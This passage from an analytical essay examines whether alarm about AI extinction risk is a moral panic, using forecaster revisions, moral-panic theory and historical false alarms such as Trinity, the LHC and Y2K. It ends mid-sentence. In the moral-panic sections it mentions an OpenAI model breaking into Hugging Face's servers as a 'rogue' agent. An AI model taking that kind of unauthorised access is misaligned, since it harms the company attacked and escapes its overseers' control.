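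Other parts of the record are less reassuring. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the story stayed in 2027 because he still considered that the single most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying". In April 2026 he lowered his estimate of the ability needed to fully automate coding because a new Claude model had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten why, but thinks it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Unless those people knew something he didn't, their influence is the sort of cause a debunker looks for.

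The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible thing to forecast, but it makes a failed forecast harder to recognize. If 2027 passes quietly, the forecasters could blame a slowdown, though they would need to show that there was one. They were also pleased that three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

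The November revision depends heavily on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed, but called this very uncertain. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation with METR's low estimate of 1.1 gives a speedup of less than 1.1, which would remove much of the case for 2027.

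METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) comes from outside the AI Futures Project and uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the Project's model. Its median date is only a few years later than the Project's, so the belief that AI research may soon be automated doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's temperament.

All these dates are about what AI will be able to do. The forecasters revise their estimates of catastrophe much less carefully. When a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked how the probability of doom had changed, one forecaster replied that he doesn't track it closely, and that bad news about governance and good news about the technology roughly cancel out. Even if the group's dates are right, the claim that AI will kill people needs a separate argument.

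The revision test also applies to reassurance. Crockford cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible, partly because each algorithm can address only a specific problem. A single AI model can now both write software and prove theorems, so that part of his argument is no longer a good reason for reassurance.

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

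In September and October 2025, the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power shortly before the end of the world. Journalists obtained recordings of them. Thiel thinks the Antichrist would rise by talking constantly about catastrophe, including catastrophe from AI, and by offering people safety under a world government. He said the Antichrist might have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries but today would be someone who wants to stop science, and he gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

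In Thelot's comparison, the superintelligence corresponds to the Antichrist, while Thiel assigns that role to the people who warn about superintelligence. Thiel's lectures contain a prophecy, a deceiver and an approaching end, so a critic who dismisses warnings about AI because of their apocalyptic form has to dismiss Thiel's warning too. His version is also hard to test, since anyone who predicts a disaster and offers protection from it fits the description, whatever they do afterwards.

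Without the reference to the Antichrist, Thiel's worry is that a government strong enough to stop AI everywhere could become a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. That would be an existential risk in its own right, because people would permanently lose their say in what happens. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which somebody would have to enforce. The Book of Revelation doesn't help us judge how dangerous that would be, because the danger depends on what powers the enforcers get and who can take those powers away.

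## Is alarm about AI a moral panic?

Other critics compare alarm about AI to a moral panic, a wave of public alarm and hostility that exceeds the actual threat. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the enormous outcry in Britain over minor scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s.

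Cohen thought such episodes tend to follow a sequence, which Critcher (2008) breaks into six steps in *Moral Panic Analysis*. People come to see a group or condition as a threat to society's values. The mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, experts offer diagnoses and cures, and the authorities take measures. Then the trouble fades, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Early on, journalists exaggerate what happened, predict dire consequences if nobody acts, and turn a name such as "Mod" into a symbol of menace. Cohen called the people portrayed this way "folk devils". He believed adults were reacting as much to what these young people stood for as to what they did.

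In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda defined a moral panic by five criteria rather than a sequence of stages. People worry more than before about some group's behavior (concern) and treat the group as an enemy (hostility). At least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious (consensus). The worry is out of proportion to the harm (disproportionality), and it flares up and dies down quickly (volatility).

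### How well AI fits the checklist

Concern is the easiest criterion to meet. The share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*.

AI also attracts hostility. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes students booing any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies and activists throwing acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam. But folk devils, the people blamed in a moral panic, usually have little power, and these protesters are angry at some of the richest companies in the world. Someone who fears extinction through misalignment may have no folk devil, because she expects an accident. Goode finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil.

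Consensus is weaker, since some researchers warn of extinction while the heads of AI companies promise abundance and cures for all diseases. In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) thinks that society rarely reacts unanimously any more, because there are more media outlets and the accused can answer back. Many episodes that start as moral panics now turn into culture wars between groups of similar strength, and the dispute about AI looks more like a culture war. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require agreement only within a segment of society, so the label could still apply, but almost any strongly held opinion would meet that requirement.

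As for volatility, the Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) predicts that panic about a new technology subsides once people start using it and see that alarmists exaggerated. That hasn't happened so far. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to AIgazine's *Pew Survey 50% of Americans More Concerned Than Excited About AI*. A worry that grows for years isn't volatile, though it may still be mistaken. It may also still count as a moral panic, since sociologists apply that term to the long-lasting European witch hunts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

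*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for a moral panic about AI, using 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and repeated surveys of a panel of Dutch people. If a panic was under way, both the articles and the respondents should have become more negative over time and attributed more influence to ChatGPT. The study found no clear sign of a panic in either, and the news people had seen ultimately made no difference to their views of ChatGPT's effect on society. This is good evidence about one chatbot in one country during its first year. It doesn't test whether people feared extinction too much, because a computer can score how negative a sentence is but can't judge whether that negativity is justified.

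That leaves disproportionality, on which Goode and Ben-Yehuda said the whole concept rests.

### Can anyone measure disproportion?

In 1972 and 1973, the British press reported a wave of muggings, supposedly a new kind of crime. Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978) that the official reaction was out of all proportion to the threat. They based this partly on crime statistics, which hadn't become dramatically worse.

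The criminologist P. J. Waddington replied in 1986, in an article reprinted as *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (Waddington 1995), that Hall and colleagues had confused the rate of change with the amount of change. To take invented numbers, if robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and then to 2,100, the growth rate falls from 50% to 40%, even though the second increase is larger. His more basic objection was that they had no criterion for judging whether a reaction was proportionate, so they couldn't distinguish a panic from a sober appraisal of a real problem.

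In 2002, Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders went further and argued that disproportionality raises so many difficulties that it is nearly useless as a guide. Their case was the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s, which they thought was in proportion to the threat people faced.

Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, answered that if nobody can compare alarm with threat, then nobody can say that the alarm about LSD was proportionate. This is a little unfair, since critics can argue that the comparison is impossible and that, even if it were possible, it would show the alarm to be proportionate. But Goode is right that Cornwell and Linders can't rely on the alarm having been proportionate while holding that the comparison is impossible.

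Goode's evidence about LSD is more persuasive. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind. In 1967 *Science* published a shoddy study that appeared to show that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation four years later attracted far less attention. Alcohol, which can cause delusions and does irreversible harm to fetuses, provoked nothing like the same outrage. Goode concludes that people were more alarmed about LSD than about things that did as much harm or more, not that LSD was harmless.

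He also lists clues that a panic may be under way. People pass on atrocity stories that turn out to be false. They present rare bad outcomes as typical, and they use words like "plague", "scourge" and "unprecedented". Reporters don't check whether the reported harms are happening. Politicians propose suspending ordinary constitutional protections, and activists find a way to connect their own causes to the threat.

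### A harm that hasn't happened yet

People could check the alarm about LSD against evidence. Scientists could examine chromosomes, and a reporter could have asked how many users had jumped off buildings. Fears of human extinction by AI cannot be checked this way, because there would be no past cases whether the risk was negligible or large.

If the chance of human extinction this century is one in a million, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive is about 8,000. If the chance is 1%, the expected number is 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. A front page about the end of humanity would be absurd in the first case and quite reasonable in the second, even though no deaths have been recorded in either.

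Goode's method would classify every warning about an unprecedented harm as a panic. By this standard, the fear of nuclear war in 1962 was a panic, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. The method still works for AI where there is a record. For example, Luccioni and LaCroix cite findings that initial fears about AI companions, such as the fear that they would replace human relationships, were often exaggerated.

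Goode's clues can be applied without a record of harm, and several of them fit AI. *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023. The same year, the technology critic Tristan Harris publicized the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, the figure came from one survey question, which only around 150 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered. When an interviewer pointed this out, Harris said not to trust one survey, but he used the figure again in a *New York Times* essay a few weeks later.

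That was careless, but a larger survey of AI researchers later that year gave a broadly similar result, so the badly supported claim turned out to be roughly right about what researchers think. The clues are useful for judging how carefully people are talking about a danger, but they are a poor guide to its size.

The reaction to the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 shows how much the label "moral panic" depends on other judgments. Garland thinks the reaction met all five criteria, yet six months after the attacks several leading experts on moral panics refused to call it one. They didn't know how large the danger was, and he suspects they also thought it would be indecent to debunk people's fear when so many had just died. Once emotions had cooled, other scholars applied the term to the same reaction. They were surer how large the threat was and less worried about giving offense.

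To call alarm about AI a panic, a critic needs an estimate of the threat and a view of how much alarm a threat of that size deserves. The estimate needs independent support, since it is circular to argue that the threat must be small because the alarm is a panic. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, openly assumes its conclusion when it says that the question isn't whether people who warn of extinction are right, "since they are not", but why they say such things.

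### A panic that the makers started

Luccioni and LaCroix give a more careful version of the charge. They point out that "AI" can mean a computing method, a particular model, an app, an industry or a superintelligence that doesn't exist. People switch between these meanings without noticing. Protest posters show killer robots as well as statistics on chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that when people treat all of this as a single agent with a will of its own, they reinforce the image that AI companies want to promote.

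Luccioni and LaCroix also think the AI panic reverses Cohen's model, in which authorities and campaigners condemn a group with little power. With AI, the executives and chief scientists of the leading companies raise the alarm about their own products, and the folk devil is an imaginary machine. Luccioni and LaCroix consider this good marketing, which is a reason to be careful with what insiders say but doesn't settle how dangerous a superintelligence would be. They add that the alarm lets companies avoid blame. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's servers, they write, people discussed the quirks of "rogue" agents instead of asking whether OpenAI had met its ordinary security duties.

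The last point holds whether or not extinction is likely. The point about vagueness is also correct, but it applies to the phrase "the panic about AI" as well. Their examples of resistance to AI include artists who refuse to use image generators and neighbors who object to gas turbines. Measuring the air would test the neighbors' complaint, but it wouldn't help determine whether a misaligned superintelligence could be controlled.

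The reversed model does not account for many of the people who warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak about the danger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down AI development, does not sell AI products.

Luccioni and LaCroix describe existential risk as inflated from the start and note that superintelligence may never exist, but they don't estimate how likely the risk is. Yet their main complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from exploited workers and strained power grids, depends heavily on that estimate. Such talk would be a distraction if the risk were one in a million, but it would be strange not to discuss a 5% risk. They also describe opposition to data centers as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 American midterm elections, which casts some doubt on whether voters have been distracted.

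### "Clearly exaggerated"

Borkowska and Jackson (2026), in *From moral panic to pragmatic governance*, want to replace panic with what they call pragmatism. They recommend that governments, companies and universities focus on observable problems, such as biased data and unclear responsibility, and address them with audits, incident databases and published tests. They describe some fears, "such as AI triggering human extinction", as "clearly exaggerated".

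Borkowska and Jackson give no argument for calling these fears "clearly exaggerated". Their sentence cites a study of how awareness of AI and beliefs about it differ between societies, an article about AI as a "promising technology", and *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause extinction. Their reference list also includes a newspaper article in which Tegmark complains that technology companies have distracted the world from that risk. Perhaps they meant the citations to support only the rest of the sentence, where they say that such fears draw attention to wider issues, but then they cite nothing for "clearly exaggerated".

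Their definitions don't fill the gap. In a table that contrasts panic with pragmatism, the examples of panic include facial recognition that misidentifies people because of their race. Elsewhere, they treat this as a documented harm. It counts as panic in the table because people raise it without proposing a solution, so a fear can be entirely accurate and still be a panic in their sense. But the table also lists "halting or heavily regulating AI" as a panicky response, so proposing the wrong solution counts as panic too.

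Those who prefer to focus on observable problems have a sound reason, since people can measure these problems and find out whether a remedy works. That is a reason to start with them, but it isn't evidence that harms nobody has yet observed are unlikely. If governments wait to observe extinction before acting, they will be too late to prevent it.

Borkowska and Jackson are more convincing about jobs, because there they compare the fear with data. Field studies found that AI assistants made people more productive at routine tasks, and that the least experienced workers often gained the most. From this and other research, they conclude that mass redundancy isn't inevitable, but that complacency isn't justified either. The main studies date from 2023 and the systems have improved a great deal since, so the conclusion may need revising in light of newer data.

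### Extinction panics and technopanics

Some writers use the word "panic" without claiming that the danger is small. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper (2024) studies the history of fears about human extinction and argues that they spike when science, technology and politics change quickly, then subside as people get used to the changes.

His main example is the 1920s, after a world war and a pandemic. In 1924 Winston Churchill published an essay, "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", in which he wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots exterminate humankind. When it opened in Tokyo, a biology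 professor named Makoto Nishimura was so alarmed that he set out to build a benevolent robot.

The record of these fears is mixed. Some people predicted that machines would replace human labor, which didn't happen. But two decades after Haldane's remark, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities, and Harper accepts that the nuclear fears of the Cold War had a real basis. He takes comfort from humanity's survival so far, although only survivors can write such histories.

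Harper defines an extinction panic by the conviction that humans are too selfish and violent to save themselves. He objects to this conviction because he wants people to act, and those who think they are doomed see no point in it. Governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons less than a year after Churchill's essay, which also warned about poison gas, and Harper wants them to treat AI as an urgent public priority too. By his definition, someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can prevent it may well be panicking, but the woman with the 5% estimate isn't, because she expects humanity to survive.

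Harper also calls these episodes elite panics, which powerful people encourage when they fear losing their position. That may explain some of the gloom, but Harper uses the example of Churchill to show that a worried politician can still be right about the bomb.

The critics who speak of a "technopanic" are less sympathetic to the warnings. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use Thierer's 2013 definition of a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to the appearance or use of a medium or technology. This definition doesn't require the reaction to be disproportionate, so an intense and fully justified response would still be a technopanic. They acknowledge that the label doesn't mean a technology is harmless, and that many critics of AI argue in a levelheaded way.

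Proposed signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language, references to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping government control, and indifference to the harm a proposal could do. The last is the most useful sign because ignoring harm is a fault in any argument. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Anyone who proposes this should estimate how likely such a war would be and how many people it would kill. But Yudkowsky makes such an extreme proposal because he thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so a critic has to dispute that estimate and not just his tone.

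One of Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' examples of extreme rhetoric is hardly extreme. Tegmark wrote that if superintelligence drives humanity extinct, it will probably be because it became competent while having goals that conflict with ours, not because it turned evil. He makes a calm, conditional claim and rejects the same film plot that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complain about. They seem to have included it because it mentions extinction.

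### What the concept is good for

Defenders of the concept of moral panic say that critics often attack a careless use of it. Critcher writes that researchers use the concept to test whether people are distorting an issue, and that finding a distortion doesn't mean the problem doesn't exist. The problems in the cases he reviews range from almost complete fabrications to major problems that public debate misrepresents.

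In the 1980s, American campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. The issue had become prominent after a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in 1981. Strangers do abduct children, but most missing children are runaways or are with a relative, so parents who picture a stranger in a van will look for the wrong thing. Distorted fears of AI could do similar damage. A legislature that got its idea of the danger from films might ban armed robots and ignore a system that had no body or malice but was pursuing the wrong goal.

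Cohen's work on moral panic also helps explain why public alarm is weak evidence of danger. Newspapers sell more copies when people are frightened, and politicians can gain from a scare, so alarm can grow without the threat growing. A sudden, widespread worry about AI therefore doesn't prove that AI is dangerous.

Sociologists have sometimes been too quick to call a fear a moral panic. Garland recounts that in the 1970s many criminologists liked the idea so much that they used it to dismiss claims that crime was rising, while recorded crime kept rising. Jock Young, who may have been the first to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, later led a group of left-wing criminologists whose slogan was to take crime seriously.

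Cohen later wrote a book about denial, which Garland treats as the opposite of moral panic. People can deny that something happened, accept that it happened but say it was something else, or admit what it was but say it wasn't so bad. After an AI model breaks into another company's servers, for example, someone can call the report hype, call the break-in an ordinary software bug, or say that it did no harm. Any of these claims might be true, but each needs evidence, as does the claim that the break-in was a step towards catastrophe.

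Garland also describes how the scholar Philip Jenkins changed his mind. Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and he planned a book to show that the same was true of child pornography on the internet. When he investigated, he found a great deal of it, much of it worse than most people can imagine, and he wrote a book to raise the alarm instead.

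## How often have past alarms about technology been false?

Philip Jenkins expected to find another false alarm because he had already found so many, and people often reason about AI in the same way. *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (Atkinson and Moschella, 2024) includes fears of AI among 40 "widespread myths" about technology and concludes that technology's effect on society is overwhelmingly positive. If nearly all earlier alarms were false, that would be a good reason to be skeptical of the next one, but nobody has a reliable count of how many were.

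### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, about fourteen hazards that authorities had been too slow to act on. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable. The second volume (2013) covers this mistake in a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Many came from publications by a few critics of regulation, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

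Hansen and Tickner count a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities took measures such as a ban or a warning label against a suspected risk, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity didn't pose that risk. High confidence means at least 67%, on a scale they took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

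| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which harmed spruce and fir forests at high altitude |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics of the alarm ignored radioactive waste |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
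| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. Their virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as experts knew, no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. Swine flu did not return that winter.

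Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but others thought distributing it would then take too long. Preparing the vaccine was easier to justify than giving it to everyone at once.

The saccharin warning was also reasonable in 1977, because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer and nobody could have known then that the mechanism doesn't seem to apply to humans. Food irradiation looked dangerous after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, but later reviews found it safe for consumers. American officials correctly predicted that Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, would return in 1971, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

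Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alarms that somebody had already called false and found that only four were. Because the cases were selected this way, they can't be used to estimate the share of all alarms that are false. If anything, the selection should have produced too many false alarms, so the low number is striking, provided that they sorted the cases correctly.

Louis Anthony Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) responded to an earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), which had accepted the same four cases as false alarms. Cox objected that it counted risks as real on weak grounds, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. He argued that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as "real".

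The standard for declaring something harmless, however, is very strict. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If regulators can almost never clear a suspected carcinogen, most false alarms about cancer will stay in the undecided group. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

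The definition also leaves out alarms that never led to regulation. In 1998 a small study of twelve children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the twelve authors later withdrew their support, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. No government restricted it, so the case doesn't count as a false alarm. The Scientific Alliance, a British group that opposes what it sees as excessive precaution, complained on the website of the Cambridge Network that under this definition, a scare that activists are still promoting can't be a false positive until a regulator acts on it. (It also wrongly claimed that the review had left the MMR question open.)

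This objection is right if the question is how often alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner's definition makes sense for their own question, which was how often precaution leads to needless regulation. But false alarms can do harm without any regulation. They could harm the woman who stopped saving for retirement, for example. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false would raise the number of false alarms to 15, compared with 28 real risks. That number is too high, because one of the eleven concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

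Even a correct count of real risks wouldn't show how many fears were inflated. Acid rain is a real risk, but American researchers found in 1996 that most forest ecosystems showed no known damage from it. Someone who had predicted the death of most American forests would have exaggerated.

The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different result. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, he used decades of hindsight to judge the warnings in 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971. He found that 18 were valid and 13 (42%) were not. His cases are a better sample for this purpose because an earlier researcher had picked them for being controversial, not for being false. But the sample leaves out warnings that never became controversial, and the verdicts are open to dispute. For example, Mazur considers a 1959 scare about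 weedkiller on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution proved true more often than those from government agencies or campaigners. Hype made no difference, so a warning's tone does not help identify false alarms.

### Checking a warning before the experiment

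Some alarms about technology have concerned the whole world, and a few of the people responsible for the technology tried to find out in advance whether the alarms were true. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more nuclei, until all the air had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe estimated that this was very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory that built the bomb, still travelled to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they needed more experiments.

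Such a fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. I. J. Good's loop of self-improving machines has the same kind of threshold. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a 1946 report in which Teller and two others calculated that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion produced it. The three deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, so most errors in their data would mean the real danger was even smaller than they calculated.

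By then, however, the first bomb had already exploded, in July 1945. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the test, so nobody could rule out ignition by experiment. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s, without being told their purpose, and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller had assumed.

People often quote a probability that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, but its origin is unclear. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton insisted on odds below three in a million before the project could continue. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times lower. Both versions go back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Bethe told Scientific American that it had never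 occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire.

Particle colliders provoked a similar fear, this time from outside the laboratory. In 1999 Walter Wagner, who had studied physics, wrote to *Scientific American* asking whether a new collider on Long Island might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but he raised another possibility, that "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter, might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

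The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave theoretical reasons why dangerous strangelets wouldn't form. It also cited evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

Physicists used the same approach for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concludes that any microscopic black holes would evaporate before they reached the detector walls. If they lasted instead, cosmic rays must have been making them too. Some of the ones from cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while a collider could make slower ones that stay inside it. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the fast ones, and these stars have survived. The collider has run for years without a black hole harming anyone.

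The reviews give strong reasons for calm, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warned against taking very small probabilities in such reviews at face value. A safety argument gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

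Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

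American bomb designers made such an error in 1954. They expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment has a one in ten or one in a hundred chance of containing an error, and uses this as a rough ceiling on the risk from the collider. The real risk is far lower, because an error in a proof of safety doesn't make a machine dangerous. A second, independent argument also makes the case for safety much stronger. If physicists are wrong about how black holes evaporate, the survival of old stars is still evidence that the collider is safe.

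The formula also lowers extreme estimates of doom. If someone has an argument that extinction is 99.9% certain, but accepts a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk of extinction if it is, her overall estimate should be about 90%.

No natural experiment was available to settle whether the fear of "grey goo" was justified. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, the machines would number more than 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they could find enough raw material. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the idea famous in a magazine essay in 2000.

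The arithmetic is correct, but the machine would also need to feed on whatever it found and get rid of its heat. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that fast replicators would give off enough heat for people to detect them early. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague pointed out that factories have no use for machines that can replicate in the wild, so somebody would have to build them on purpose. Nobody has done so, and although such a machine may still be possible, the fear that one would soon get loose by accident was inflated.

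### When people heed a warning, and when they don't

Programmers used to store years as two digits to save memory, so many computers were going to mistake the year 2000 for 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager warned about this in his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000". Anyone could test for the problem by setting a computer's clock forward. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

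Faults that repairers missed show that the warning about the Y2K bug was well-founded. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But Italy and Russia had few serious problems, even though they had prepared much less than the United States. The comparison is imperfect, because they depended less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired, but it still suggests that the predictions of general collapse were inflated.

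Successful prevention can make even a large danger look imaginary. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases found in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use. According to a UN estimate in a presentation for the health network CHE (2013), the agreement prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Manufacturers knew how much they had spent on new equipment, but nobody can identify the people who were spared cancer. The ozone layer is among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases because a 1994 book had dismissed the danger.

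To tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm, people need evidence that doesn't depend on whether the disaster happened. For example, scientists had measured severe ozone loss over Antarctica before countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It also helps to compare places that took different precautions, as with the year 2000 bug, but a danger to the whole world may leave no places to compare.

People ignored the warning about asbestos for so long that there is no doubt it was right. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. She had a plausible mechanism and some cases of illness, but no statistics. Examining a few hundred workers would have cost little, yet no government study did so for more than thirty years. When one finally did, it found that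 about a quarter had scarred lungs. Britain then regulated the dust in factories, but didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that asbestos still kills more than 200,000 people a year.

### Extinction leaves no witnesses

Anyone who checks past warnings of human extinction will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. If a thousand inhabited planets each carry out an experiment that has a 50% chance of destroying them, about 500 will survive, and historians on all of those can truthfully write that every extinction warning so far has been wrong. If they conclude that another such experiment is safe and their planets carry it out, about 250 of those planets will be destroyed.

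Philosophers disagree about how far people should discount their own survival as evidence, but there is other evidence to use. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so the historical record is a better guide to disasters of that size than to extinction. The physicists' natural experiments also largely avoid survivorship bias, because people on Earth could still have been here to notice if cosmic rays had been destroying white dwarfs across the galaxy.

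### Which past alarms does AI resemble?

A reference class is the group of past cases people use to estimate the probability of a new one. To see how much the choice of class matters, suppose that a certain sign, such as warnings from people who build the technology, appears in 60% of true alarms and 15% of false ones. (These numbers are invented.) If 10% of alarms in the class are true, then out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are true and 60 of these show the sign. Of the 900 false alarms, 135 show it too. An alarm with the sign therefore has a 60/195, or 31%, chance of being true.

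If 30% of the alarms in the class are true, there are 180 true alarms with the sign and 105 false ones, so the probability is 180/285, or 63%. This is Bayes' rule, which for a base rate b gives

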